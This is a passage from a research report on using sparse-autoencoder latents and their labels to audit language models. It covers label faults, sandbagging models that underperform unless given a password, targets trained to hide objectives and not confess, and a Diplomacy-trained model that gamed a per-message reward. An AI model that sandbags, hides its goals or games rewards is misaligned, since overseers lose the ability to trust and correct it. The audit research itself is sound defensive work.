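Searching by example can find a latent that the auditor wouldn't have thought to describe. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, and Sonnet replied that it had, although it cannot do this. Among the latents active just before the reply, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they held this latent at twice its maximum activation, Sonnet gave the word and said it couldn't really forget. A search of the labels for "lying" would probably have missed this latent.

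A single latent may not match a concept cleanly, so *MAxBench* (2026) uses several. It scores every latent by how well its activation on a sentence's last token separates positive from negative examples, then tests different numbers of the top-scoring latents.

Baker chooses the number of latents automatically for an image generator by finding the smallest set that lets a simple classifier keep 95% of the accuracy it gets with the whole dictionary. The classifier's negative examples are other parts of the same images, so they share the positive examples' style and background. In text, pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept would serve the same purpose.

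### Why most matches are irrelevant

Even an accurate search can return mostly irrelevant latents when the dictionary is large. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000,000 latents are relevant. A matcher that finds 80% of them returns 16. If it also wrongly matches 0.1% of the other 999,980, it returns about 1,000 irrelevant latents, for a total of about 1,016. In general, if $N$ is the number of latents, $R$ the number that are relevant, $r$ the share of relevant latents found, and $q$ the share of irrelevant latents wrongly matched, then

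$$\text{precision} = \frac{rR}{rR + q(N - R)} = \frac{16}{16 + 1{,}000} \approx 1.6\%$$

Finding all 20 relevant latents would raise precision only to 2%. Cutting the false-match rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 14%. An auditor with a large dictionary therefore gains more from a stricter matcher than from a more inclusive one.

The auditor can shorten the list by keeping only matches that fire on the assistant's turn in a chosen set of conversations. Suppose 12 of the 16 relevant matches fire there. The length of the list then depends on how many of the false matches also fire:

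| Stage | Relevant | Irrelevant | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 20 | 999,980 | 0.002% |
| Label matches | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| Also active, if 2% of false matches fire | 12 | 20 | 38% |
| Also active, if 20% of false matches fire | 12 | 200 | 6% |

The higher rate is more realistic when the conversations share the query's topic. If an auditor searches for "misleading medical advice" and runs the model on medical conversations, many of the false matches will be medical latents that fire whether or not the advice is misleading.

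This filter also discards four relevant latents that the label search had found. They may not fire in the chosen conversations, or may fire only on the user's turn, as a latent for the user's gender might. Running more conversations recovers some of these latents but weakens the filter, since more irrelevant latents will fire at least once. The auditor can compensate by keeping only latents that are more active in the chosen conversations than in ordinary ones.

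Filtering latents by activity before searching their labels produces the same list and can make the search easier. If 2% of a million latents fire somewhere in the assistant's turn, their labels total about 300,000 tokens, which a language model could read without an embedding search.

### InterpAgent: from a stated goal to prompt groups

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built InterpAgent, a system that automates searching by example. The user states a goal, such as finding latents for Spanish text or for safety. The agent generates groups of prompts, runs them through the model and records how strongly each latent fires on each prompt. It then compares one group with the rest using the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether one group's activations tend to rank higher than the other's.

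A latent passes if its p-value is below 0.001 after correction for multiple tests, its Cohen's $d$ is above 0.3, and its activation is sufficiently higher in the group. A language model then judges whether each remaining candidate is specific and relevant to the goal. The table shows the results for five language families in the dictionary for the first layer of a Gemma 2 model.

| Language family | Candidates from the statistical test | Kept by the language model |
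|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 753 | 30 |
| Romance | 2,453 | 18 |
| Slavic | 571 | 8 |
| Semitic | 3,394 | 6 |
| East Asian | 1,182 | 7 |

Overall, the language model kept 69 of 8,353 candidates, or 0.8%. Statistically significant differences between groups of prompts are therefore common and don't show that a latent represents the concept. The language model may also have rejected some relevant latents, since there was no known correct list to check its choices against.

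With harmful prompts, the search found no validated latents in the first layer, one in layer 8 and three in layer 11. In another test, a user asked for a latent related to hazardous content and mentioned explosives. The agent selected one after comparing sensitive prompts with matched harmless ones. Steering against this latent weakened the chat model's refusal of a sensitive request, but the model still refused an unrelated illicit one. This is good evidence that the latent contributes to refusal, though it comes from only a few prompts.

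Comparing groups can't reveal what they have in common. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also applied their method to neurons in a small model trained on Python code, where earlier researchers had identified four neurons involved in closing strings. The method found two. One that it missed, neuron 985, fires on both single and double quotes, which the search had put in separate groups. Similarly, an auditor who compares a model's answers to experts with its answers to beginners won't find a flattery latent if the model flatters both.

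### When the auditor doesn't have the concept

The main limit of searching by description is that the auditor must already have the right concept in mind and the label must contain it. Latent 30277's examples look technical, so its label would probably omit the concept, and an auditor who had guessed correctly could still miss it. Searching by example does not depend on the label, but the auditor still needs prompts that evoke the concept, and InterpAgent also needs prompts sorted into groups.

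Jiang and colleagues tested how closely labels match known differences between texts. They had a model answer the same questions in several tones and looked for the latents whose frequency rose most in each. For a casual tone, the top latent's label was about casual slang and informal speech. For an organised tone, the label was about transitions between questions and answers in educational content, and for an imaginative tone, it was about groups gathering to share stories. An auditor who searched for "imaginative" could easily have missed the latent that best distinguished those answers. Across all tones, GPT-5 rated the labels of the top five latents 0.8 out of 1 on average for similarity to the true tone, so most labels were at least related to it.

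When a suitable label exists, searching for latents by description can find behaviour that an ordinary text search misses. Jiang and colleagues ran texts through a "reader" model, recorded each latent's highest activation in every text, and used the latents that matched a query to rank the texts. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a search using ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the latent-based search returned a text that kept repeating itself. The reader model doesn't need to have written the texts, so an auditor can use this method on transcripts from a model whose activations are unavailable.

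Labels can also help auditors find patterns that they hadn't thought to search for. Jiang and colleagues looked for pairs of latents that often fired in the same texts but had dissimilar labels. They measured co-occurrence with normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of texts in which latent $i$ fires, and $p(i,j)$ is the share in which both fire. The NPMI is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always fire together. Latents for "dog" and "pet" would score highly, but their labels are similar, so the method discards the pair as obvious. In one test, it kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2.

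The researchers applied this approach to the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open chat model, pairing latents in the prompts with latents in the responses. Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts co-occurred with latents for "hope" in the responses, because a set of mathematics answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". When they tested Tulu-3 on new prompts, they found it had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for coding problems. A language model that searched the same data for correlations didn't find this one. The auditor didn't have to suspect anything beforehand, but needed the training data and had to read the matching texts to understand the labels.

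### Grouping latents into hypotheses

A single latent may be too narrow to suggest a hypothesis, so a method called Meta-Autointerp uses a language model to group latents with related labels. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and used it to study how a Qwen3 model changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate, form alliances and betray one another.

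Researchers ran transcripts of 900 games through Gemma 3 27B and a sparse autoencoder with 262,000 latents. They looked only at the assistant's tokens and searched for latents whose activity rose or fell over training. A language model labeled these latents and rated from 1 to 5 how useful each would be for understanding the player's behaviour. It discarded those rated below 3 and grouped the rest into "meta-features". One meta-feature combined four latents, including ones for empire and royal titles, into the hypothesis that the player increasingly acted as Napoleon.

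The latents also revealed a flaw in the training. The model earned a small reward for each message it sent, and a latent for duplicate messages became more active late in training. The researchers investigated and found that the model had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A text-matching program confirmed both trends.

In the first of two user studies, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing how the researchers produced them. Yan and colleagues then tested whether hypotheses helped language models tell which of two 250-token excerpts came from later in training. The table compares meta-features with single latents and with hypotheses that a language model drew from summaries of the games.

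| Source of the hypotheses | Rated worth exploring | Rated easy to apply | Significantly helped language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
| Meta-features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Single latents | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |

The experts liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but few of these hypotheses helped the language models. Grouping latents into meta-features improved results on every measure. Single latents still did worse than meta-features after the same filter had removed the dull ones, so filtering alone does not explain the gain.

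However, the language-model test may make the hypotheses look more accurate than they are. For a hypothesis that a behaviour had increased, the researchers chose a late excerpt that showed the behaviour and a random early one, so even a false hypothesis could lead to the right excerpt. When they chose both excerpts at random instead, the average gain in accuracy from the SAE hypotheses fell only from 8 to 7 percentage points.

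The second study gave 32 people the same kind of task and collected 277 answers about 18 hypotheses. Without a hypothesis, they were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy was higher with 7 of the 12 meta-features and with only 1 of the 6 hypotheses from summaries. The best meta-feature, about dividing the map into spheres of influence, raised accuracy to 100%, while one about negotiating in foreign languages lowered it to 20%.

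These figures for individual hypotheses are rough, because each hypothesis received only about eight answers if half of all answers came from the unaided condition. The reported gains also all use the same 48% baseline, so they don't account for some pairs of excerpts being harder than others. Averaged across hypotheses, accuracy was 57% with the meta-features and 32% with the hypotheses from summaries. Yan and colleagues think the short excerpts hurt the summary hypotheses more because those describe strategies that unfold over a whole game. Sparse behaviour was a problem for the meta-features too. In the foreign-language case, several pairs of excerpts contained no foreign language, so participants had nothing to look for.

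## How wrong and over-broad labels mislead auditors

Searching by description, grouping latents and skimming a shortlist all depend on labels, and many labels are wrong. A wrong label can make an irrelevant latent look suspicious, which creates a false lead, or make a relevant latent look dull or unrelated, so that the auditor passes over it.

### Four kinds of fault

A label is too broad if it covers many texts on which the latent doesn't fire, and too narrow if the latent fires on many texts that the label doesn't cover. It names the wrong concept if the latent responds to something else that often occurs alongside that concept. A label may also name a concept when the latent responds to a word form (a particular word or string of letters, regardless of what it means).

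*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, with labels from Neuronpedia. The first example in the table comes from He, Zhao and colleagues, and the other three from Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt.

| Fault | Label | What the latent did |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions" | Fired on a comment about the Dart programming language, but not on an instruction about an HTML button |
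| Too narrow | "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Also fired on a photographer's exposure settings |
| Wrong concept | "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Fired after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
| Word form | "references to coffee" | Fired on the letters "coff", including in "coffin" |

Broad labels mostly cause false leads. An auditor who suspects that a model tampers with web pages would search for "web development" and find the Dart latent, which has little to do with web pages. Broad labels can also make auditors miss a relevant latent. If the model sabotaged only Dart programs, an auditor skimming a list of active latents might skip the Dart latent because its label would fit almost any coding task.

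Narrow labels mostly cause missed latents, because a search for anything the label omits won't return them. But if the "hazards" latent fires during a conversation about cameras, the auditor may conclude that the model is representing some danger. A label for the wrong concept regularly causes both errors. For example, a search for wine would return the "drinks" latent, but a search for poisoning would not.

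Latents that respond to a word's spelling are especially misleading when the word has a sinister meaning. Suppose a latent labeled "treason" actually responded to the letters "treas". It would fire whenever the model discussed Treasury bonds, and an auditor reading only labels would see "treason" active while the model gave financial advice.

The "coff" latent also affects what the model writes. Ronge and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The ordinary model wrote about a coffin, but when the researchers steered against the latent, it used words like "casket" instead. This latent is in layer 29 of 32, where many latents help choose the next token, so a response to spelling is not very surprising there. But they found another example in layer 18, near the middle of the model, where a latent labeled as being about Morocco also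 fires on "morsel" and "morals".

The categories can overlap. The "exposure" latent may represent several related concepts, which would make its label too narrow, or it may respond only to the word. Testing the latent on a text about workers who breathed toxic fumes, written without the word "exposure", would help distinguish these two possibilities.

### Two labels with nearly the same score

An automated score can conceal which kind of error a label will cause. Suppose a latent fires on 50 test texts and not on another 50. One label is broad and matches 48 of the first group and 30 of the second. Another is narrow and matches 15 of the first group and none of the second. Their balanced accuracies are

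$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{48}{50} + \frac{20}{50}\right) = 0.68 \qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{15}{50} + \frac{50}{50}\right) = 0.65$$

| | Broad label | Narrow label |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts matched | 48 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Other texts matched | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Recall | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.68 | 0.65 |

A gap of 0.03 is within sampling error for a test of this size, so the scores don't favor either label, but the labels would cause opposite errors in an audit. With the broad label, an auditor searching for any topic in the 30 wrongly matched texts would find the latent and might spend time on a false lead. If the latent had the narrow label instead, an auditor interested in any of the 35 activating texts that label leaves out would probably never see the latent.

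A false lead usually does less harm than a missed latent, because the auditor can dismiss it after a few minutes with the examples. Broad labels are therefore better for searching, until false leads fill the shortlist. The narrow label is a better starting point for explaining why the latent fired, since every text it matches activates the latent. A filter that kept only labels scoring above 0.7, like the one Dugan and colleagues used for their text detector, would discard both the broad and the narrow label.

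Recall and precision should therefore appear separately next to each label. A list of the errors is even more useful. If the 35 missed texts are all about photography, whoever reads them can correct the label immediately.

### Labels that don't tell latents apart

Nearly identical labels on different latents also mislead auditors. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 labels mentioning coffee across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Three latents in different layers, including the "coff" latent, share the label "references to coffee" but fire on different parts of the same passage and have different effects when used for steering.

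In layer 18, five latents have labels about coffee, including one for cafés and coffee culture and another for coffee's cultural significance. The researchers wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the café latent, and measured how strongly all five latents fired on each list. Each latent should have been the most active of the five on its own list if the labels separated them well, but only two were. The "cultural significance" latent fired less strongly than the general coffee latent even on the terms written for its own label.

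Given this result, an auditor who chose one of the five latents by its label, to steer or monitor the model, would have little reason to expect the right one. The latents may still differ in ways that nobody has described, so the result doesn't show that they are interchangeable. Several of the labels are also so similar that it is hard to write distinctive words for them.

A few labels are badly wrong about how common the latent is. Ronge and colleagues list six latents that fire on more than 90% of all tokens, including these:

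| Label | Layer | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | 15 | 96.7% |
| "financial and regulatory terms related to government policies and economic frameworks" | 7 | 96.6% |
| "references to accountability and oversight in institutional settings" | 30 | 93.9% |

An auditor checking whether a model resents oversight could easily notice the third latent, which would be active on about 188 tokens of a 200-token answer on any subject. The TF-IDF-style score almost eliminates this kind of false lead because it multiplies the latent's mean activation by only about 0.06.

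Other latents respond mainly to the special token at the beginning of every text, where activations can be orders of magnitude higher than on ordinary words. One labeled "monetary values and financial information" reaches 156 on that token, and another with a label about weight loss reaches 100.5. Ranking latents by their maximum activation over a whole conversation could put both near the top every time, so auditors should leave out the first token.

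Ronge and colleagues looked for problems and reported selected examples, so their study doesn't show how common these faults are. They also found labels that worked well, such as "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" for a latent that fired on such words and made the model's stories sorrowful. Newer explainer models write more accurate labels than Neuronpedia's defaults, so recent labels probably contain fewer of these mistakes.

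### Readable labels that miss the point

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) checked separately whether labels made sense and whether they supported the explanation built on them. Unlike the others in this report, its dictionary is trained on the vectors that a model uses to score each possible output token rather than on activations, so a latent corresponds to a group of tokens instead of a set of passages.

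The researchers used these latents to explain why a model prefers one word to another. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", for instance, Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" far above "insect". The latents that contributed most to the difference had top tokens related to defects, crashes and debugging. A language model wrote the labels from each latent's top tokens, and one of the researchers then checked the 99 labels in the paper's figures:

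| Result of the check | Labels |
|---|---|
| Readable, including some with an ambiguous meaning | 85 |
| About token form, such as capital letters or leading spaces | 14 |
| Relevant to the explanation, with an effect in the right direction | 66 |

At least 19 of the 85 readable labels were irrelevant to the explanation or had the wrong effect. One latent that slightly raised the score of "guilty" in a sentence about a jury had "happy" and "happily" among its top tokens. Its label was easy to understand but didn't help explain a verdict. The share of relevant labels ranged from 24 of 32 in a set of technical examples to 11 of 24 in a set of general ones.

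The researchers repeated part of the check with a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave it each latent's top 20 tokens, without the labels or the researcher's ratings, and asked it to classify the latent as coherent, mixed or about token form. All three runs agreed on 93.4% of the latents, which shows that the model is consistent but not that it is right. The majority verdict matched the researcher's rating for 81.8% of the 99 labels, and where the two differed, the model usually chose "coherent". An auditor who uses a language model to check labels should allow for this leniency.

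These percentages don't apply to ordinary SAEs, because a dictionary trained on output tokens is bound to contain many word forms. But in ordinary SAEs too, a label can be readable without being relevant. An auditor can confirm that a latent represents hedging and still have no evidence that the model hedges to hide something.

Some properties may also be hard to describe in any label. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately written criteria predict people's preferences. One of their four methods for finding criteria selected the SAE latents that best predicted preferences, then had a language model describe what the texts activating each latent had in common. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, a model that used up to 144 written criteria ranked a random popular story above a random unpopular one about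 67% of the time. A model trained on the stories themselves did so 73% to 79% of the time, depending on how many irrelevant cues the researchers removed.

Better wording closed little of the gap. Two people who read stories and other texts with especially large gaps could often name a quality, such as novelty or a surprising twist, but struggled to describe it further. The study compared whole models and didn't test whether labels fitted individual latents, so it is only indirect evidence about latent labels. Still, it suggests that some low-scoring labels may belong to latents that a short phrase can't describe well. For those latents, auditors will learn more from the example passages than from another attempt at a label.

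### Labels on models that hid their abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest look at misleading labels in an audit. One team trained five models, and another tried to work out which were sandbagging, or performing below their true ability on a test. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on certain evaluations unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless. The first team could also give any model a "distractor", a harmless oddity such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

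The auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 with training allowed. They classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, they wrongly flagged all three harmless models, largely because the distractors made them look suspicious.

The auditors didn't use SAEs, which would have taken a lot of time to train for every model. After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers applied Goodfire's public SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak, which are versions of that model. They ranked latents by how often and how strongly each one fired on 100 ordinary instructions and on transcripts of the evaluations, then read Goodfire's labels for the top ones.

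Several of these labels were about errors, hedging and refusal. A latent for explaining a programming error was among Cedar's ten most active on each of the 100 ordinary instructions. Oak's top ten included a latent for careful, hedged language on 99 of the instructions and one for rejecting the user's request on 60. The original Llama model's top latents on the same instructions were mostly about things like step-by-step reasoning and list formatting.

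The table shows average activation per sample, first on ordinary instructions and then on evaluations. The evaluation averages are the published totals divided by the largest sample count for any latent in that model's list, so the true averages may be slightly lower. A dash means the latent was not among the ten strongest.

| Label (shortened) | Cedar | Oak | Original Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a programming error | 1.41 → 1.41 | 0.37 → 0.35 | – → 0.11 |
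| Careful language with hedging | 0.79 → 0.45 | 1.86 → 0.18 | – → – |
| Should reject the user's request | – → – | 0.73 → 0.17 | – → – |
| Explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request | – → – | – → 0.30 | – → 0.53 |

If the first three latents reflected sandbagging, they should have been more active on the evaluations, where the models underperformed, but none was. Oak's hedging and refusal latents were at least four times weaker there. The comparison is imperfect because evaluations contain different kinds of text from ordinary instructions. Oak also sandbagged only selectively, so a rise on particular tasks could be lost in its averages. Still, a general side effect of fine-tuning would explain the figures at least as well as deliberate errors would.

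The last row contains the most suspicious pattern, and the original Llama model shows it most strongly. Its most active latent on the evaluations had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model never explicitly refused. That latent wasn't among its top 20 on ordinary instructions. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that auditors could have taken this as evidence of sandbagging. The label may be accurate, since the evaluations included hacking exercises that could activate a latent about refusal. If so, auditors who accused the model of sandbagging would have been misled by an accurate label.

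The researchers also looked for latents with relevant meanings outside the top ten. The activity of one, labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", increased more from ordinary instructions to evaluations in Cedar than in the original model or in Cedar with the password. But much of this difference arose because the latent had unusually low activity in Cedar on ordinary instructions, and its activity only weakly tracked how much the model underperformed. In Oak, the latent was about equally active with and without the password.

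A latent with an innocuous label may deserve more attention. Latent 33404, labeled "Indonesian and Malay language grammatical particles", was Cedar's second most active latent on ordinary instructions and was in Oak's top five, but it wasn't in the original model's top ten. Hoffend's latent 33404 was more active when the reward-model-bias target concealed its objective. It comes from a dictionary of the same size for the same layer, so it is probably the same latent. Its appearance in three fine-tuned models with different behaviours suggests that it responds to some effect of fine-tuning rather than to any particular secret. Malay grammar is unlikely to explain its activity. Labels describe when a latent fires in the original model, and fine-tuning can change when it fires.

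Taylor and colleagues say they remain "largely divided" over how useful SAEs would have been to the auditors. Labels about errors and refusal stood out in the sandbagging models even on ordinary instructions, so auditors might have become suspicious without a comparison model. But the original Llama produced a false alarm. Latents related to Oak's distractors were also active and would have given the auditors more harmless oddities to explain. They couldn't estimate how often the method would wrongly flag a harmless model, because the game's three harmless models came from different base models and the researchers ran no SAEs on them.

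Knowing the answer also affects which labels seem important. Someone who knows that Cedar makes mistakes on purpose will notice "programming error" and ignore the labels for Malay grammar and percentage signs, which ranked nearly as high. An auditor during the game would have had to choose among these labels without knowing about the deliberate mistakes.

### How little of the evidence comes from blind audits

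None of this section's evidence about faulty labels comes from a blind audit. Ronge and colleagues, and He, Zhao and colleagues, tested labels on models with no planted behaviour. He, Shen and colleagues hid the researcher's ratings from the language model that repeated the check, but nobody was looking for a hidden behaviour. The SAE analysis that followed the blind sandbagging game was not itself blind.

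These studies show that labels can be wrong in ways that would plausibly mislead an auditor. They don't show how often wrong labels cause audits to fail, or how many failures better labels would prevent. In one controlled test, an auditing agent had a fitting label and still failed, so correct labels aren't always enough. Researchers have tested the remedies below mainly by whether they improve labels, so it is also unclear how many audit failures they would prevent.

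### Checking a label before relying on it

The quickest check is to reread the examples and look at the exact tokens on which the latent fires, which takes about a minute per latent. A language model can do a first pass. *SAEVerbalizer* includes a prompt for this that contains a label and a set of marked examples, identifies the token with the highest activation in each, and requires a yes or no answer for every example. Rereading exposes labels that never fitted the examples, but it won't reveal the "coff" problem if every example on the page is about coffee.

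To find such cases, the auditor has to write new texts. Four short ones are enough to separate a concept from a word form:

| | Letters "coff" present | Letters "coff" absent |
|---|---|---|
| About coffee | "She met him at the coffee shop" | "She ordered an espresso" |
| Not about coffee | "They lowered the coffin" | "The zebras crossed the river" |

A latent that tracks the concept should fire on both texts in the top row, and a latent that tracks the letters should fire on both texts in the left column. Ronge and colleagues exposed most of their faulty labels with short texts like these. Whole sentences work better than single words, because a latent such as the "drinks" one may not fire without the words "cup of". The auditor should write several texts of each kind, since Tian and colleagues' sensitivity study found that even a well-understood latent can fail to fire on a suitable text.

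Auditors can also compare two labels by writing a sentence from each and measuring how strongly it activates the latent. The sentence about an HTML button, written from the Dart latent's default label, gave an activation of zero. A sentence written from He, Zhao and colleagues' more specific label, which mentions Dart and its core library, gave 135.5. The highest activation previously recorded for that latent was 80.6. Running a few sentences through the target model takes almost no compute, so this is probably the most efficient check. It requires access to the model and its dictionary, which someone reading labels on a website may not have.

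Ronge and colleagues trust steering more than labels. Steering tests whether a latent affects the topic its label describes, but the result depends on how strongly the latent is amplified. When they amplified a tennis latent slightly, the model's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. It became tennis only when they doubled the strength. An auditor therefore can't reject a label after one failed attempt, and has to generate and read text at several strengths.

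Keeping several labels for each latent helps when individual labels are too narrow. If three labels each covered a different 30% of the texts that activate a latent, together they would cover 90%. Writing the extra labels takes little compute, but searching all three could return up to three times as many false matches. An auditor can avoid many of these by searching only one label per latent and reading the others for shortlisted latents.

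Having several labels for a latent is most useful when they are based on different evidence, such as passages that activate it strongly, passages that activate it more weakly, and the tokens it promotes, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues found worth adding. Labels that one model generates from the same passages tend to share the same mistake. If the labels disagree, the auditor should read the examples before accepting any of them.

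A correctly labelled latent can also mislead auditors if it is active in every model, and comparing the target with a harmless model addresses this problem. If the auditors in the sandbagging game had found a refusal latent at the top of a model's list, they could have seen from the original Llama's results that it was little reason for suspicion. Running the same prompts through a second model takes little compute, but the two models must be closely related for one dictionary to work on both. The only trusted model the auditors had was Llama 3.1 8B, which has its own dictionaries, and their latents don't correspond to those for the 70B model.

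The original model isn't always a good enough comparison. After adjusting for activity on ordinary instructions, Taylor and colleagues found that the "incorrect information" latent was significantly more active on evaluations in Oak than in the original Llama. An auditor with only those two models could have concluded that the latent was a sign of sandbagging. But the latent was about as active when Oak was given the password and no longer sandbagged, so the difference probably came from some other effect of fine-tuning. Auditors won't normally have the password. They could instead fine-tune the original model on similar but harmless data, which requires a training run and some idea of how the developer trained the target.

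## Controlled tests of auditing agents that use latents

Researchers can test whether latents help auditors by providing latents in some audits, withholding them in others, and comparing how often the auditors find a planted behaviour. Human auditors are poorly suited to these tests because they would remember the answer if they repeated an audit. An auditing agent starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can repeat an audit many times and change one tool at a time.

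### An agent for the first auditing game

In 2025, Bricken and colleagues built an investigator agent and tested it on the reward-model-bias target that human teams had investigated. The agent could talk to the target model, search its training data by meaning, and look up SAE latents. Under realistic conditions, the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs.

The agent tended to stick with its early ideas. This is a problem when the target has dozens of odd behaviors, because the agent succeeds only if it finds the goal behind them. Bricken and colleagues therefore ran many agents in parallel and added an outer loop that pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

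Extra attempts alone could explain much of this gain. If each run succeeds 13% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1 - 0.87^n$$

The chance that at least one run is correct is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. The pooled system therefore did about as well as four separate runs would if someone could always recognise the correct one.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. However, the benefit of latents depended on the SAE's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the invented Oxford study. The first SAE may have worked mainly as a search tool for incriminating documents, which is the objection discussed earlier.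 Alternatively, the second may never have learned a latent for a concept missing from its training text.

Bricken and colleagues also developed and tested their agent on the same game. They took steps to avoid overfitting, but acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other targets.

### AuditBench and its SAE tool

AuditBench tests tools on 56 target models, made by training each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, and defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and half from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.

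Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess, in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on transcripts in which another model had rewritten any confessions. The other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, and the resulting models confessed less often.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted up to ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the guesses captured the planted behaviour, so the auditor would do worse with only one guess.

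The researchers compared 13 sets of tools. The default agent could only chat with the target and set its system prompt. Each of the other sets added one tool. With each set, they ran the agent 16 times per target, for a total of 896 runs.

The SAE tool takes no input and returns a list that the researchers prepared in five steps:

1. They ran the target on 50 fixed prompts, such as "What question are you hoping I never ask?"
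2. They read the activations at layer 50 with Goodfire's public SAE for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B.
3. At each token, they kept the 50 latents with the highest activation.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the labels and removed latents about syntax, formatting and generic assistant behaviour.
5. Haiku then scored how well the labels at each token formed a specific theme, from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded tokens that scored below 0.4.

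The filters are necessary because the unfiltered list would be enormous. If each prompt has 40 tokens, the third step produces

$$50 \text{ prompts} \times 40 \text{ tokens} \times 50 \text{ latents} = 100{,}000 \text{ entries}$$

At 15 tokens per label, that is 1.5 million tokens to read, 60 times as many as the agent writes in a whole investigation. Researchers at Anthropic describe the same difficulty, saying that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them "boring". They have experimented with training an SAE on the model's activations averaged over a whole turn. A 40-token turn with 50 active latents per token would then give 50 entries instead of 2,000.

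AuditBench's filters could also remove useful latents. In the fourth step, Haiku is instructed to "be very aggressive" and to exclude any latent without a meaningful description. This removes the thousands of latents in Goodfire's dictionary that have no public label, some of which may represent harmful concepts. The instructions for the fifth step call for rejecting themes about the assistant's communication style, but several planted behaviours, such as becoming ever more peppy during a conversation, are matters of style. The coherence score also disadvantages a relevant latent that appears among unrelated ones.

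Another weakness is that most of the prompts are questions about the target's secrets rather than tasks in which it would show its behaviour. Cywiński and colleagues had found that latents barely helped an auditor identify a secret word when the user asked for it directly. The tool also ranks latents by raw activation, without discounting those that are common in ordinary text or comparing activations with the original Llama's. Its poor results are therefore stronger evidence against this way of using latents than against latents in general.

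### What the SAE tool added

The default agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Chat was usually enough to find some behaviours but not others. The agent identified the models that withhold information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but the models that defer to mistaken users in 17 of 64.

SAEs provided little benefit with any of the four kinds of training. The most successful tools did not read activations at all:

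| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's turn, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing tool, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

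In text completion, the target continues raw text without a chat format. Sampling the user's turn makes the target write the next message as the user, and prefilling makes its answer begin with chosen words. In the versions with generated prompts, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and all the results come back at once.

The five tools that use the target's internals, including steering, helped mainly on the easier targets. On models that had learned from documents and had supervised training against confession, the success rate with these tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for the default agent. The tools brought almost no gain on models with the same supervised training that had learned from conversations. On the KTO-trained models, they lowered the average by 3.5 percentage points for those taught with documents and 3.8 for those taught with conversations.

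These figures come from a corrected version of the benchmark. In the original KTO data, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply belonged. As a result, some models finished an answer and then invented the user's response. Sheshadri and colleagues found the problem by scanning 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

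The fault shows why audits are hard to score. An agent gets no credit for reporting a real but unplanned habit, so the scores measure only how well agents find the planted behaviour.

#### The anti-regulation model

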